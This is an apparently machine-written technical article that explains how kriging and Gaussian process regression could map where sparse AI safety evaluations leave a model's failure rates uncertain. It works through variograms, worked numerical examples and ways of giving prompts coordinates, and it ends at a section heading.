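# Kriging variance as a coverage map for sparse AI safety evaluations

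## What a sparse safety evaluation leaves unknown

Kriging is a statistical method for predicting a quantity at unmeasured places from measurements at a few other places. It originated in South African gold mining. For each unmeasured place, it gives a prediction and a variance, which is the expected squared error of that prediction if the method's assumptions hold. A map of the variance shows a mining company where its boreholes are too far apart to support an estimate.

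People who test the safety of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have a similar shortage of measurements. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts a typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day. If prompts, the texts users send to a model, can stand in for places, and the rate at which the model misbehaves can stand in for the ore, kriging would map where the existing tests provide information and where they provide almost none. The map is trustworthy only if the rate of misbehaviour varies fairly smoothly between similar prompts, and the evidence on that is mixed.

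### How an evaluation works

An evaluator sends a model a finite list of prompts, many of them requests the model should refuse, and records one or a few responses to each. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) gives one to three as the usual number. A judge, either a person or a second language model with a written rubric, then marks each response as pass or fail. Developers routinely run such tests on new models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests (one message, one reply) somewhat more often than its recent predecessors had.

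In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 42 had a thousand entries or fewer, and the smallest had 40. About half were hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few contained natural exchanges between users and models. Of the 144 datasets, 78.5% were only in English.

A model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. The *failure rate* of a prompt x, written p(x), is the probability that one sampled response to it breaks the safety criterion, with the model, its settings and the judge held fixed. The evaluator can't observe p(x) directly, only whether each sampled response passes or fails.

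The fixed conditions can change the failure rate a good deal. In Broadwater's tests on 90 prompts, Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model from Google, had a failure rate of 5.4% when only harmful responses counted as failures, and 19.5% when responses that should have been refusals counted too. The failure rate of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% to about 3% as Broadwater raised the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, from 0 to 0.8. Judges also make mistakes. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, checked their automated judge against a human on 200 responses, and the two agreed on 80% of them. A failure rate therefore always depends on the judge, and changing the judge can affect it as much as changing the model.

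*Prompt space* is the set of possible prompts, with a distance that measures how alike two prompts are. Unlike two boreholes, two sentences have no obvious distance between them, so the evaluator has to define one. Evaluators usually base it on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings tend to be close together. Broadwater and Broadwater used embeddings of 1,024 numbers, which makes every prompt a point in a 1,024-dimensional space.

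The *target distribution* describes how much weight each prompt should have in the evaluator's conclusions, for example based on expected use. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on challenging requests from production traffic and from human red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures. These two sources weight prompts differently, so their failure rates may differ.

Even a list that suits its purpose is only a sample from the target distribution. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is wider for the population, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not over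 the population.

### Three questions about failure

Let w(x) be the weight of prompt x in the target distribution, with the weights adding to one. An evaluator might ask for any of the following.

- The average failure rate over all use, R = Σ w(x) p(x). Multiplied by the number of requests, it gives the expected number of failures.
- The average rate in one region of prompt space, say medical questions in Swahili. The formula is the same, with the sum running only over prompts in the region and the weights rescaled to add to one there.
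- Whether any prompt in a region fails badly, which depends on the largest p(x) in it. This is the figure that matters against an attacker, who needs to find one bad prompt and can then reuse it.

Suppose a model always fails on one of 1,000 equally common prompts and never fails on the other 999. Its average failure rate is 0.1%, but the rate is 10% in a region of ten prompts that includes the bad one, and 100% on the bad prompt itself. An evaluator could report the average accurately without knowing the other two rates.

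Jones and colleagues define three related quantities. "Worst-query risk" is the largest failure rate p(x) among n sampled queries. "Behavior frequency" is the share of queries whose failure rate exceeds some threshold. "Aggregate risk" is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one response, which equals 1 minus the product of (1 − p(x)) over those queries. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high failure rate. If every query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, then 100,000 queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

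### What zero failures prove

Evaluators often see no failures for a prompt or even a whole category, but this does not show that the failure rate is zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes about its own results that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same problem arose much earlier in medicine and engineering. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand of medical risks with no observed cases, and later work in reliability engineering on failure modes that had not yet occurred.

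What a clean result does give is an upper limit. Suppose each draw fails with probability p, independently of the others. One draw passes with probability 1 − p, and n draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Now find the value of p at which a clean run has exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the rate above which n such tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

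| Draws, all clean | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

When the draws are repeated responses to one prompt, the limit applies to that prompt's failure rate. Five clean responses are compatible with a prompt that fails almost half the time, and many prompts with five clean responses did fail when Broadwater and Broadwater sampled them 150 times. When the draws are prompts taken at random from a distribution, with one response to each, the limit applies to the average rate R, because a single draw fails with probability Σ w(x) p(x) = R. The row for 520 in the table corresponds to AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) computes the same 0.57% for a clean run on it.

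Evaluators can easily confuse the failure rate per prompt with the failure rate per response. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that counted as a failure. The 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of failing responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate relevant to users.

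Both uses assume that results are independent, and this is their weak point. Broadwater notes that repeated responses may share conditions on the server that runs the model, which would make the calculated margins too narrow. The problem is larger for prompts, because many benchmarks consist of families of paraphrases built from a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey sampling, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation of results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modeling the dependence itself to calculate the actual limit.

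The limit on R also applies only to the distribution that supplied the prompts. Kaur points out that if every failure fell in a region that test prompts almost never come from but real users' prompts nearly always do, the test would find no failures and the deployed model would fail constantly. Kaur also compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That comparison concerns ordinary use, and the benchmarks may well be closer to real attackers' requests, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of such requests to compare them with.

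Even with the right distribution and independent draws, the failure rates of individual regions, and of the worst prompt in each region, stay mostly unknown. A region that makes up 1% of the target distribution receives about five of 520 random draws. If all five are clean, the upper limit on that region's failure rate is 45%, whatever the overall figure. Smaller regions may receive no draws, which leaves the limit at 100%. Counting alone also gives no limit for an untried prompt, and the worst prompt in a region may be untried. Even 150 clean responses to one prompt provide no information about the prompt beside it unless something connects the two failure rates.

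### The analogy with mining

Ore estimation depends on such a connection. Danie Krige was a South African mining engineer who worked on the gold deposits of the Witwatersrand, where companies made very large investments based on reserve estimates. According to USGS's *Kriging* (1996), the poor reliability of those estimates, given the size of the decisions, drew Krige to the problem. *From Kriging to Spatial AI* (Fuentes and Patterson, 2026) credits Krige's 1951 work with showing that estimates improve when they use the association between samples from different locations. Krige's correction moved the estimate for a block of ground partway from the average of the samples inside it towards the average of the whole orebody.

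In the 1960s the French engineer Georges Matheron turned this into a general theory and named the method after Krige. Matheron gave each sample its own weight, chosen to minimize the expected squared error. The meteorologist Lev Gandin independently developed nearly the same method. *The origins of kriging* (Cressie, 1990) uses the term to mean optimal linear prediction in space, in any field.

Mapmakers could already estimate values between samples, for example by giving nearer samples more weight. In a 1980 paper on soil mapping, Burgess and Webster objected that those methods provided no estimate of their own error. Kriging provides one because it uses a model of how strongly nearby values resemble each other to calculate both the prediction and its uncertainty. It produces two maps, one of estimated grades and one of the uncertainty of each estimate.

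For a safety evaluation, kriging would produce one map of predicted failure rates across prompt space and another showing where those predictions rest on little evidence. The variance would be low for a prompt close to many tested ones, and for a prompt far from all of them it would be nearly as high as if no tests had been run. This would help most with estimating failure rates in particular regions of prompt space, where there are too few tested prompts to rely on simple counting.

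The analogy with kriging requires a distance under which nearby prompts are alike in whatever makes the model fail. An embedding captures general similarity of meaning, but a change of wording that barely moves the embedding might still turn a refusal into compliance.

For kriging to be useful, failure rates must also be correlated between nearby prompts, and the correlation must fade with distance. Without any correlation, each test would be informative only about its own prompt, and if the correlation never faded, a few tests anywhere would be enough for the whole space. Nearby gold grades are correlated because of the geology that formed the deposit. A similar correlation is not guaranteed in a trained model's failure rates, so the evaluator has to look for it in test results.

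Estimating how quickly the correlation between test results falls with distance requires tests that are close together. A list of 500 prompts contains 124,750 pairs, but if almost all of them are far apart, they can't show how quickly the correlation falls at short distances. The measurements are also cruder than in mining, where a laboratory assay returns a grade. A prompt with a true failure rate of 10% will show no failures in five responses 59% of the time. Fuentes and Patterson add that a single curve of similarity against distance, computed over a large and varied domain, may average together regions that behave quite differently. An evaluator with few tests can hardly check for this, because doing so requires enough close pairs in each region.

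## How kriging computes a prediction and its variance

To predict the failure rate of an untested prompt, kriging starts from the average rate and adjusts it using the results at tested prompts. It gives the most weight to the tested prompts whose failure rates should be most like that of the untested one. The weights come from a correlation model, which describes how quickly failure rates become less similar as prompts get further apart. The calculation assumes that every prompt has a position and that the evaluator already has the correlation model. Estimating that model from pass-or-fail results is a separate and harder problem.

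### Random fields, covariance and the variogram

A *random field* is a model in which the value at every point of a space is a random variable, and values at different points may be correlated. A gold deposit has exactly one grade at each point, and a language model with fixed settings and a fixed judge likewise has exactly one failure rate p(x) at each prompt x. In both cases, the randomness represents what the investigator doesn't know before taking measurements.

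Kriging needs two functions to describe the field. The mean μ(x) is the rate the evaluator expects at x before any testing. The *covariance function* C(x, x′) measures how far the rates at two prompts tend to depart from their means together:

C(x, x′) = E[(p(x) − μ(x)) (p(x′) − μ(x′))],

where E stands for the expected value. When x and x′ are the same prompt, this is the variance of p(x).

An evaluator observes only one field, at only a few points, and so cannot estimate a separate covariance for every pair of prompts. The usual remedy is to assume *stationarity*, meaning that the same mean and the same correlation model hold throughout prompt space. Pairs of tests from one region then provide information about pairs in another. Fuentes and Patterson distinguish several strengths of this assumption. Second-order stationarity requires a constant mean and a covariance that depends only on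 the separation between two points. Intrinsic stationarity is weaker and restricts only the differences between values at two points.

Stationarity is a strong assumption in prompt space because it implies that differences in failure rate grow with the distance between prompts at the same pace among cooking questions as among requests for malware. Burgess and Webster warned soil surveyors against interpolating across "cliffs" and advised them to treat the two sides of a known sharp boundary separately. An evaluator who knows that a jailbreak prefix abruptly changes the model's behavior could likewise treat prompts with and without the prefix separately.

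A further simplification, isotropy, makes the covariance depend only on the distance d between two prompts, not on direction. Fuentes and Patterson give air pollution as an example of a field that is not isotropic, since it may be more strongly correlated along the prevailing wind than across it. The covariance between prompts could also depend on direction if, for example, a change of language reduced it more than an equally large change of subject.

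The *variogram* contains the same information as the covariance function, in a form that is easier to compare with data. It is half the average squared difference between the rates at two prompts a distance d apart:

γ(d) = ½ E[(p(x) − p(x′))²] = C(0) − C(d).

The second equality holds because, with a constant mean, the expected squared difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, or 2C(0) − 2C(d). Terminology varies, and the National Research Council's *Geostatistical Analysis of Spatial Data* (1991) reserves the word variogram for the expected squared difference and calls half of it the semivariogram.

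Three numbers summarize a typical variogram.

- The *sill* is the level at which the curve flattens out. It equals C(0), the overall variance of the field.
- The *range parameter* a sets how fast correlation fades. In the exponential model the correlation at distance d is exp(−d/a), so it falls to 37% at distance a and to 5% at distance 3a.
- The *nugget* is the value the curve approaches as the distance shrinks to zero. If it is positive, even the closest neighbors differ by some amount that nearby tests cannot predict. The name comes from gold mining, where a drill core may or may not happen to hit a nugget.

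With sill s and nugget g, the exponential variogram is γ(d) = g + (s − g)(1 − exp(−d/a)) for any d above zero.

A nugget can come from measurement error or from real variation at very short distances, and Fuentes and Patterson stress that the two lead to different predictions. Measurement error includes the chance variation that arises when an evaluator samples only ten responses. In that case the true failure rates may be smooth, and the prediction should smooth the error away. Real variation occurs if, for instance, swapping one synonym for another changes the failure rate. The prediction for a new prompt must then include that variation in its uncertainty.

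Some curves that look like correlation functions can't be used because they would give a weighted sum of failure rates a negative variance, which is impossible. The spherical model, which Matheron proposed and which fits many mineral deposits well, is valid in up to three dimensions, according to the National Research Council chapter, while the exponential model is valid in any number. An evaluator using embeddings of 1,024 numbers and ordinary straight-line distance can therefore use the exponential model but can't simply copy the spherical one from mining.

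### Deriving the weights

Suppose the evaluator has tested a single prompt x₁ and knows its failure rate exactly. The mean μ and the field variance σ² = C(0) are known too. A linear prediction for the untested prompt x₀ has the form

p̂(x₀) = μ + λ (p(x₁) − μ).

The test has no effect on the prediction if its weight λ is zero, and if λ is one, the rate at x₀ is predicted to differ from the mean by the same amount as the rate at x₁. If ρ is the correlation between the two rates, the expected squared error is σ²(1 − 2λρ + λ²), which has its minimum, σ²(1 − ρ²), at λ = ρ. If the correlation at distance d is exp(−d), a test at distance 0.5 reduces the variance by 37%, and a test at distance 2 reduces it by less than 2%.

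With n tested prompts the same reasoning needs matrices. Let K be the n × n table of covariances between the tested prompts, c the list of covariances between each tested prompt and the target, and λ the list of weights. The prediction is

p̂(x₀) = μ + Σ λᵢ (p(xᵢ) − μ).

Its expected error is zero whatever the weights, because each departure from the mean averages zero. Its expected squared error is

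V(λ) = λᵀKλ − 2λᵀc + C(0).

The first term is the variance of the weighted sum of tests, the last is the variance of the target, and the middle term subtracts what the two have in common. Setting the derivative with respect to every weight to zero gives Kλ = c, and so

λ = K⁻¹c.

Putting these weights back into V(λ) turns the first term into cᵀK⁻¹c and the middle one into −2cᵀK⁻¹c, which leaves the *kriging variance*:

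V = C(0) − cᵀK⁻¹c.

This version, which assumes the mean is known, is called *simple kriging*. C(0) is the variance before any testing, and cᵀK⁻¹c is how much the tests reduce it.

The list c accounts for how close each test is to the target, and the matrix K accounts for how much the tests duplicate one another. Simpler methods, such as inverse distance weighting, leave out this duplication. Geoff Bohling's 2005 lecture notes on kriging show its effect with six wells in an oil field. Two of the wells have almost the same covariance with the target location, 0.38 and 0.37, yet their weights are 0.15 and −0.03. The well with the negative weight is only 447 metres from another well that is more strongly correlated with the target, so it adds almost nothing. Statisticians call this screening. For an evaluator, twenty paraphrases of one tested prompt therefore count for much less than twenty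 separate prompts at the same distance from the target.

Negative weights also let a prediction fall outside the range of the measured values. Goovaerts (2019), in *Kriging Interpolation*, considers this realistic, since there is no reason to think that a survey sampled the highest and lowest values in an area. This is awkward for failure rates, because the equations don't keep predictions between zero and one.

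### An example with two tested prompts

In this example, the mean failure rate is 0.10 and the field variance is 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.10). The correlation between two points a distance d apart is exp(−d), with no nugget. The evaluator has tested prompts at positions 0 and 2 on a line and found failure rates of 0.02 and 0.30, which we treat as exact for now. The target is at position 0.5.

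The tests are 2 apart, so their correlation is exp(−2) = 0.135. Their correlations with the target are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and exp(−1.5) = 0.223. After division by the field variance, the system Kλ = c becomes

λ₁ + 0.135 λ₂ = 0.607
0.135 λ₁ + λ₂ = 0.223

and its solution is λ₁ = 0.587 and λ₂ = 0.144. The prediction is

0.10 + 0.587 × (0.02 − 0.10) + 0.144 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.10 − 0.047 + 0.029 = 0.082,

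and the variance is

0.01 × (1 − 0.587 × 0.607 − 0.144 × 0.223) = 0.0061,

a standard deviation of 0.078. Testing has removed 39% of the original variance. The nearer prompt alone would have removed 37%, so the second test hardly helps at this target.

Moving the target along the line changes the results as follows.

| Position of target | Weights | Prediction | Kriging variance |
|---|---|---|---|
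| 0 (tested) | 1, 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.587, 0.144 | 0.082 | 0.0061 |
| 1 | 0.324, 0.324 | 0.139 | 0.0076 |
| 2 (tested) | 0, 1 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0.368 | 0.174 | 0.0086 |
| 5 | 0, 0.050 | 0.110 | 0.0100 |

At a tested prompt, the prediction equals the measurement and the variance is zero. Far from both tests, the prediction approaches the mean of 0.10 and the variance approaches 0.01. At positions 3 and 5, the prompt at 0 gets zero weight because the prompt at 2 screens it completely. This complete screening is peculiar to the exponential model on a line.

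Suppose the second prompt had also shown a failure rate of 0.02. The prediction at 0.5 would drop to 0.10 − 0.08 × (0.587 + 0.144) = 0.042. The variance would stay at 0.0061, because the formula C(0) − cᵀK⁻¹c contains only covariances, which depend on the positions of the prompts and on the correlation model. The observed rates can affect the variance only if the evaluator used them to fit the correlation model.

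For a given variogram, the kriging variance doesn't depend on the measured values. Burgess and Webster pointed out that a surveyor who already has a variogram can therefore calculate the errors of a sampling design before taking any samples, and choose the spacing accordingly. Goovaerts considers the same property a limitation, because five observations ranging from 1 to 1,000 give the same variance as five in the same places ranging from 1 to 10, although a prediction from the first set should be much less reliable. In a safety evaluation, an unexpectedly high failure rate on a tested prompt doesn't raise the variance around it, which can mislead people who read the variance map as a map of danger.

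An evaluator might calculate a 95% interval as the prediction plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. This gives −0.07 to 0.24 for the original rates and −0.11 to 0.20 for the two low rates, but a failure rate cannot be negative. The factor 1.96 assumes a normal distribution, whose symmetry makes it a poor choice for a rate near zero. The weights and the variance do not depend on this assumption because their derivation uses only means and covariances, so 0.0061 remains the correct expected squared error under the correlation model. Turning it into an interval requires a further assumption about the shape of the distribution.

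### Noise from a limited number of responses

The calculation so far treats the tested rates as exact, which would require unlimited responses to each prompt. With m independent responses, the observed share of failures varies around the true rate p with variance p(1 − p)/m. At the mean rate of 0.10, ten responses give a noise variance of 0.10 × 0.90 / 10 = 0.009, almost as large as the variance of the field.

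Noise makes each test result vary more, but it doesn't change how the true rates are related. The evaluator therefore adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K and leaves c unchanged. In the example, the diagonal rises from 0.01 to 0.019. The weights at position 0.5 shrink to 0.312 and 0.095, and the kriging variance rises from 0.0061 to 0.0079.

| Responses per tested prompt | Noise variance | Weights | Kriging variance at 0.5 |
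|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.060, 0.021 | 0.0096 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.312, 0.095 | 0.0079 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.539, 0.138 | 0.0064 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.587, 0.144 | 0.0061 |

One response to each prompt removes only about 4% of the original variance. Going from ten responses to a hundred reduces the variance noticeably, but beyond a hundred the main limit is the distance between the tests and the target, which more responses to the same prompts can't reduce.

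The prediction at a tested prompt also changes. Ten responses can't produce an observed rate of 0.02, so suppose the prompt at 0 had no failures and the prompt at 2 had three. The predicted failure rate at position 0 is then 0.054, with a variance of 0.0047. Ten responses without a failure lower the estimate from 0.10 but leave it well above zero, because kriging pulls noisy results towards the mean, as Krige's correction did with ore estimates.

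The variance of 0.0079 is for the true failure rate at the target. The variance for the share of failures in a fresh batch of ten responses there also includes the batch's sampling noise, which brings it to 0.0169. The difference matters when comparing predictions with later test results.

Treating the noise as equal at every prompt is an approximation. With ten responses per prompt, the noise variance is about 0.002 at a true rate of 0.02 and 0.021 at a true rate of 0.30. If an evaluator estimated the noise separately for each prompt from that prompt's results, the kriging variance would depend on the observed values, but only through the noise term.

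### When the mean is unknown

Simple kriging requires the mean failure rate, which an evaluator seldom knows in advance. *Ordinary kriging* assumes only that the mean is constant. Its prediction is a weighted average of the test results, Σ λᵢ p(xᵢ), with weights that must add up to one so that the unknown mean cancels out of the expected error. The weights are those that minimize the expected squared error under this constraint. Solving for them takes one extra equation and one extra unknown, a Lagrange multiplier.

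In the two-prompt example with exact rates, the simple kriging weights add up to 0.731, and the known mean in effect gets the remaining 0.269. Ordinary kriging splits this 0.269 equally between the two tests, giving weights of 0.722 and 0.278. The prediction rises to 0.098 and the variance to 0.0065. If both tests had shown a rate of 0.02, ordinary kriging would predict 0.02 everywhere, whereas simple kriging would predict 0.042 at position 0.5 because it uses the known mean of 0.10.

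*Universal kriging* lets the mean vary with known features of the prompt, which for failure rates might be the language, the topic or the length of the conversation. Each feature has a coefficient estimated from the data, and the weights must satisfy one condition per coefficient. With a straight-line trend along the positions in the example, the weighted average of the tested positions must equal the target's position.

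The choice of method matters little near the tests and a great deal away from them.

| Method | What it assumes about the mean | Prediction and variance at 0.5 | Prediction and variance at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Known, 0.10 | 0.082, 0.0061 | 0.110, 0.0100 |
| Ordinary | Unknown constant | 0.098, 0.0065 | 0.167, 0.0151 |
| Universal | Unknown straight line | 0.090, 0.0065 | 0.720, 0.0826 |

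Universal kriging extends the line between the two test results to a predicted failure rate of 72% at position 5, but two results are far too few to support a trend. The large variance is some warning of this. The table also shows that the kriging variance can exceed the variance of the field when the mean is unknown, because it includes the uncertainty about the mean. With more data, the methods give more similar results. In Bohling's example with six wells, simple and ordinary kriging predict porosities of 12.83% and 12.93%, with standard deviations of 0.488 and 0.490.

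An evaluator can divide a field into a trend and correlated departures from it in more than one way. In the words of the National Research Council chapter, "What is one person's mean structure could be another person's correlation structure." If failure rates are high for prompts in Swahili, an evaluator can include language in the mean or let the correlation model represent the similarity among Swahili prompts. Fuentes and Patterson warn that a mean that is too rigid leaves the covariance to account for broad differences, while one that is too flexible absorbs correlation that would have helped with prediction.

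### The equivalence with Gaussian process regression

Machine learning researchers use the same equations under the name *Gaussian process regression*. A Gaussian process is a random field in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, derive its predictions by conditioning. They start with the joint distribution of the tested and untested values and compute the distribution of the untested values given the tested ones.

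A short argument shows why the result is identical to simple kriging. Write y for the list of test results and consider the error of the kriging prediction,

e = p(x₀) − μ − cᵀK⁻¹(y − μ).

The covariance of e with y is cᵀ − cᵀK⁻¹K, which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so learning y provides no information about e. Given the data, p(x₀) is therefore normally distributed around the kriging prediction, with the same variance as e, C(0) − cᵀK⁻¹c. This variance doesn't depend on the observed values because e is independent of them. For other distributions, the uncertainty that remains after testing generally does depend on the test results.

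The assumptions behind the two derivations differ. Kriging needs only means and covariances, and finds the best prediction among those that are linear in the data. Gaussian process regression assumes a full normal distribution, and in return its prediction is the best of any kind and its intervals have a definite probability. The vocabulary differs as well:

| Geostatistics | Machine learning |
|---|---|
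| Covariance function | Kernel |
| Range parameter | Length-scale |
| Nugget, when it represents measurement error | Noise variance |
| Simple kriging | Gaussian process with a fixed mean |
| Universal kriging | Gaussian process with basis functions and a vague prior on their coefficients |
| Kriging variance | Predictive or posterior variance |

The equivalence lets evaluators use standard machine-learning software. Rasmussen and Williams also set as an exercise the result that, under a Gaussian process with normal noise and a fixed correlation model, an additional test can never increase the variance at any point. But if new results lead the evaluator to refit the model with a shorter range, the variance can rise almost everywhere. Fuentes and Patterson add that using a single fitted covariance can understate the uncertainty, and that a full Bayesian analysis averages over the covariance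 models compatible with the data.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply these equations to generative models in *ProEval*. The points are a benchmark's questions or prompts, and the score is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. These scores are far from normally distributed, but they kept the normal noise model because it gives exact formulas for the average score. A Gaussian process classifier, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes but needs approximations, often did worse in their tests, although they say the comparison needs more work before it can support firm conclusions.

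### Predicting the average over a region

An evaluator can use *block kriging* to directly predict the average failure rate over a region B of prompt space. Mining companies need such averages because they dig out rock in blocks. Burgess and Webster devoted the second part of their 1980 soil study to block kriging.

The change to the equations is small. In place of the covariance between each test and a single target, the list c now holds the average covariance between each test and all the prompts in the region. Call this list c_B. The matrix K stays as it was. Let C_BB be the average covariance over all pairs of prompts in the region, including each prompt paired with itself. Then

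weights = K⁻¹c_B and variance = C_BB − c_BᵀK⁻¹c_B.

If some prompts matter more than others, the averages use the weights of the target distribution. When B covers all of prompt space, block kriging estimates the overall failure rate R.

Goovaerts shows that the predicted average for a region is the average of the predictions for its individual prompts. Huang and colleagues write the variance as the average of the remaining covariances over all pairs of prompts in the region. Most of those pairs consist of two different prompts, so the variance is not just the average of the individual variances.

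In the original example with exact rates, the untested prompts at positions 0.5 and 1.5 each have a kriging variance of 0.0061. The covariance that remains between these prompts after the two tests is 0.0015. If a region consists of just these two prompts, the variance of their average is (0.0061 + 0.0061 + 0.0015 + 0.0015) / 4 = 0.0038. If the region consists of many prompts spread evenly from 0 to 2, the variance of the average falls to 0.0024, although a single prompt halfway between the tests has a variance of 0.0076.

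Kriging can predict the average failure rate over a region more precisely than the rate for a single prompt because the errors partly cancel. If one prompt fails more often than predicted, another is likely to fail less often. The errors cancel less when they are more strongly correlated. For a region of N prompts, each with kriging variance v and with correlation r between any two errors, the variance of the average is v(r + (1 − r)/N). With v = 0.0061, the standard deviation for a single prompt is 0.078. For the average over N = 1,000 prompts, it is 0.0025 if the errors are uncorrelated, 0.025 if r is 0.1, and 0.055 if r is 0.5.

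Averaging cancels errors most completely when the nugget consists of real differences between near-identical prompts. If these differences account for half the field variance of 0.01, testing nearby prompts cannbring the variance for an untested prompt below 0.005, a standard deviation of 0.07. In the average over 1,000 such prompts, the same differences contribute a variance of only 0.005/1,000, a standard deviation of about 0.002. An evaluator could therefore know the region's average failure rate closely and still know little about any single prompt in it. Even the variance for individual prompts is of limited use for assessing the worst prompt in the region, because it describes typical errors.

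Huang and colleagues estimated the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, on nine benchmarks after checking only 1% of the items. One benchmark was ToxicChat, where an error means that the model's judgment of a text disagrees with a human safety label. Random sampling missed the true error rate by 6.4 percentage points on average. A Gaussian process that took its covariances from other models' results on the same items missed it by 0.2 points. One that took them from the distances between unmodified text embeddings missed it by 12.5 points, about twice the error of random sampling. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the embedding version did better than random sampling, with an error of 1.8 points against 4.0. The Gaussian processes all used the same formula for the average, so the large differences in their errors come mainly from the covariances.

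## Giving prompts coordinates and distances

The covariances depend on the coordinates the evaluator gives each prompt. If two prompts have nearby coordinates, testing one reduces the kriging variance of the other, even if the model fails on them at different rates. The evaluator therefore has to choose coordinates before fitting a correlation model, and later steps can only partly correct a poor choice.

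### Where coordinates come from

General text embeddings are the easiest coordinates to obtain. Broadwater and Broadwater took theirs from an OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-large. These embeddings mainly reflect a text's topic and wording. They require no test results and can place a prompt that nobody has sent to a model.

How well embeddings predict failures depends on the model under test. Broadwater and Broadwater also described each prompt by 35 simple features, such as length, readability and use of negation. They used the embeddings and the simple features separately to pick, from the prompts that had passed five times, the 10% that seemed most likely to fail later. For Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, the embedding picks contained 2.44 times as many later failures as a random choice, and the simple-feature picks contained 2.48 times as many. For Gemma 3n E4B, the figures were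 1.73 and 1.12, so only the embeddings helped much.

An evaluator can also define a few axes by hand and have a language model score each prompt on them. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) maps the failures of several models on two such axes. The first is how indirect a request is, from a plain question (0) to a highly metaphorical or hypothetical scenario (1). The second is how much authority the user claims, from none (0) to that of an administrator or expert (1). Hand-defined axes are easy to interpret, since an untested area might correspond to "indirect requests from self-described experts". Placing any new prompt on them requires only a rubric and a scoring model.

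These axes capture only what the evaluator already suspected would matter. A plain request for malware and a plain request for help with tax fraud both score 0 on each axis, so they have the same position. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that using two axes loses information and that failures probably vary along more than two.

Coordinates can also come from the record of which other models failed on each prompt. Suppose N models have answered every prompt. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if model i failed on prompt j and 0 if it passed, and let ȳⱼ be the share of models that failed on prompt j. Huang and colleagues estimate the covariance between prompts j and k as

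C(j, k) = Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − ȳⱼ)(yᵢₖ − ȳₖ) / (N − 1).

If the same two of four models fail on two prompts, the covariance is 1/3 and the correlation is 1, even if one prompt is about locks and the other about medicines. If the other two models fail on the second prompt instead, the correlation is −1. These coordinates describe behavior directly, but computing them requires results from several models on exactly the same prompts, so a prompt that no model has answered has no coordinates.

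They can also make the kriging variance misleadingly low. If all N models passed a prompt, the formula gives that prompt a variance of zero, as if the new model's failure rate on it were known before any test. In addition, N records vary in at most N − 1 independent directions. With 16 earlier models, 15 suitably chosen noise-free tests would therefore reduce the variance to zero on every prompt, however large the benchmark.

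The new model must also fail in roughly the same places as the old ones. Huang and colleagues found that a badly chosen pair of earlier models could increase an estimate's error up to a hundredfold. So their method groups models by their failures on other benchmarks and makes no estimate if the new model's group has fewer than three members.

Coordinates can also come from inside the model under test. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a small set of harmful prompts through a model and recorded its hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They then found the directions in which these states varied most and used a new prompt's position along each direction as a coordinate. They wanted a measure of coverage that would not increase when testers added harmless prompts or rewordings of the same harmful request. Ignoring harmless prompts suits a search for jailbreaks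 better than a search for failures on ordinary requests.

| Coordinates | What they capture | What they require | Can they place a new prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General embedding | Topic and wording | Only the text | Yes |
| Hand-defined axes | Properties the evaluator chose | A rubric and a scoring model | Yes |
| Other models' failures | Shared patterns of failure | Several models' results on the same prompts | Only after other models have answered it |
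| Hidden states | The tested model's own processing | Access to its internals and a set of harmful prompts | Yes |

### Similar meaning and similar behavior

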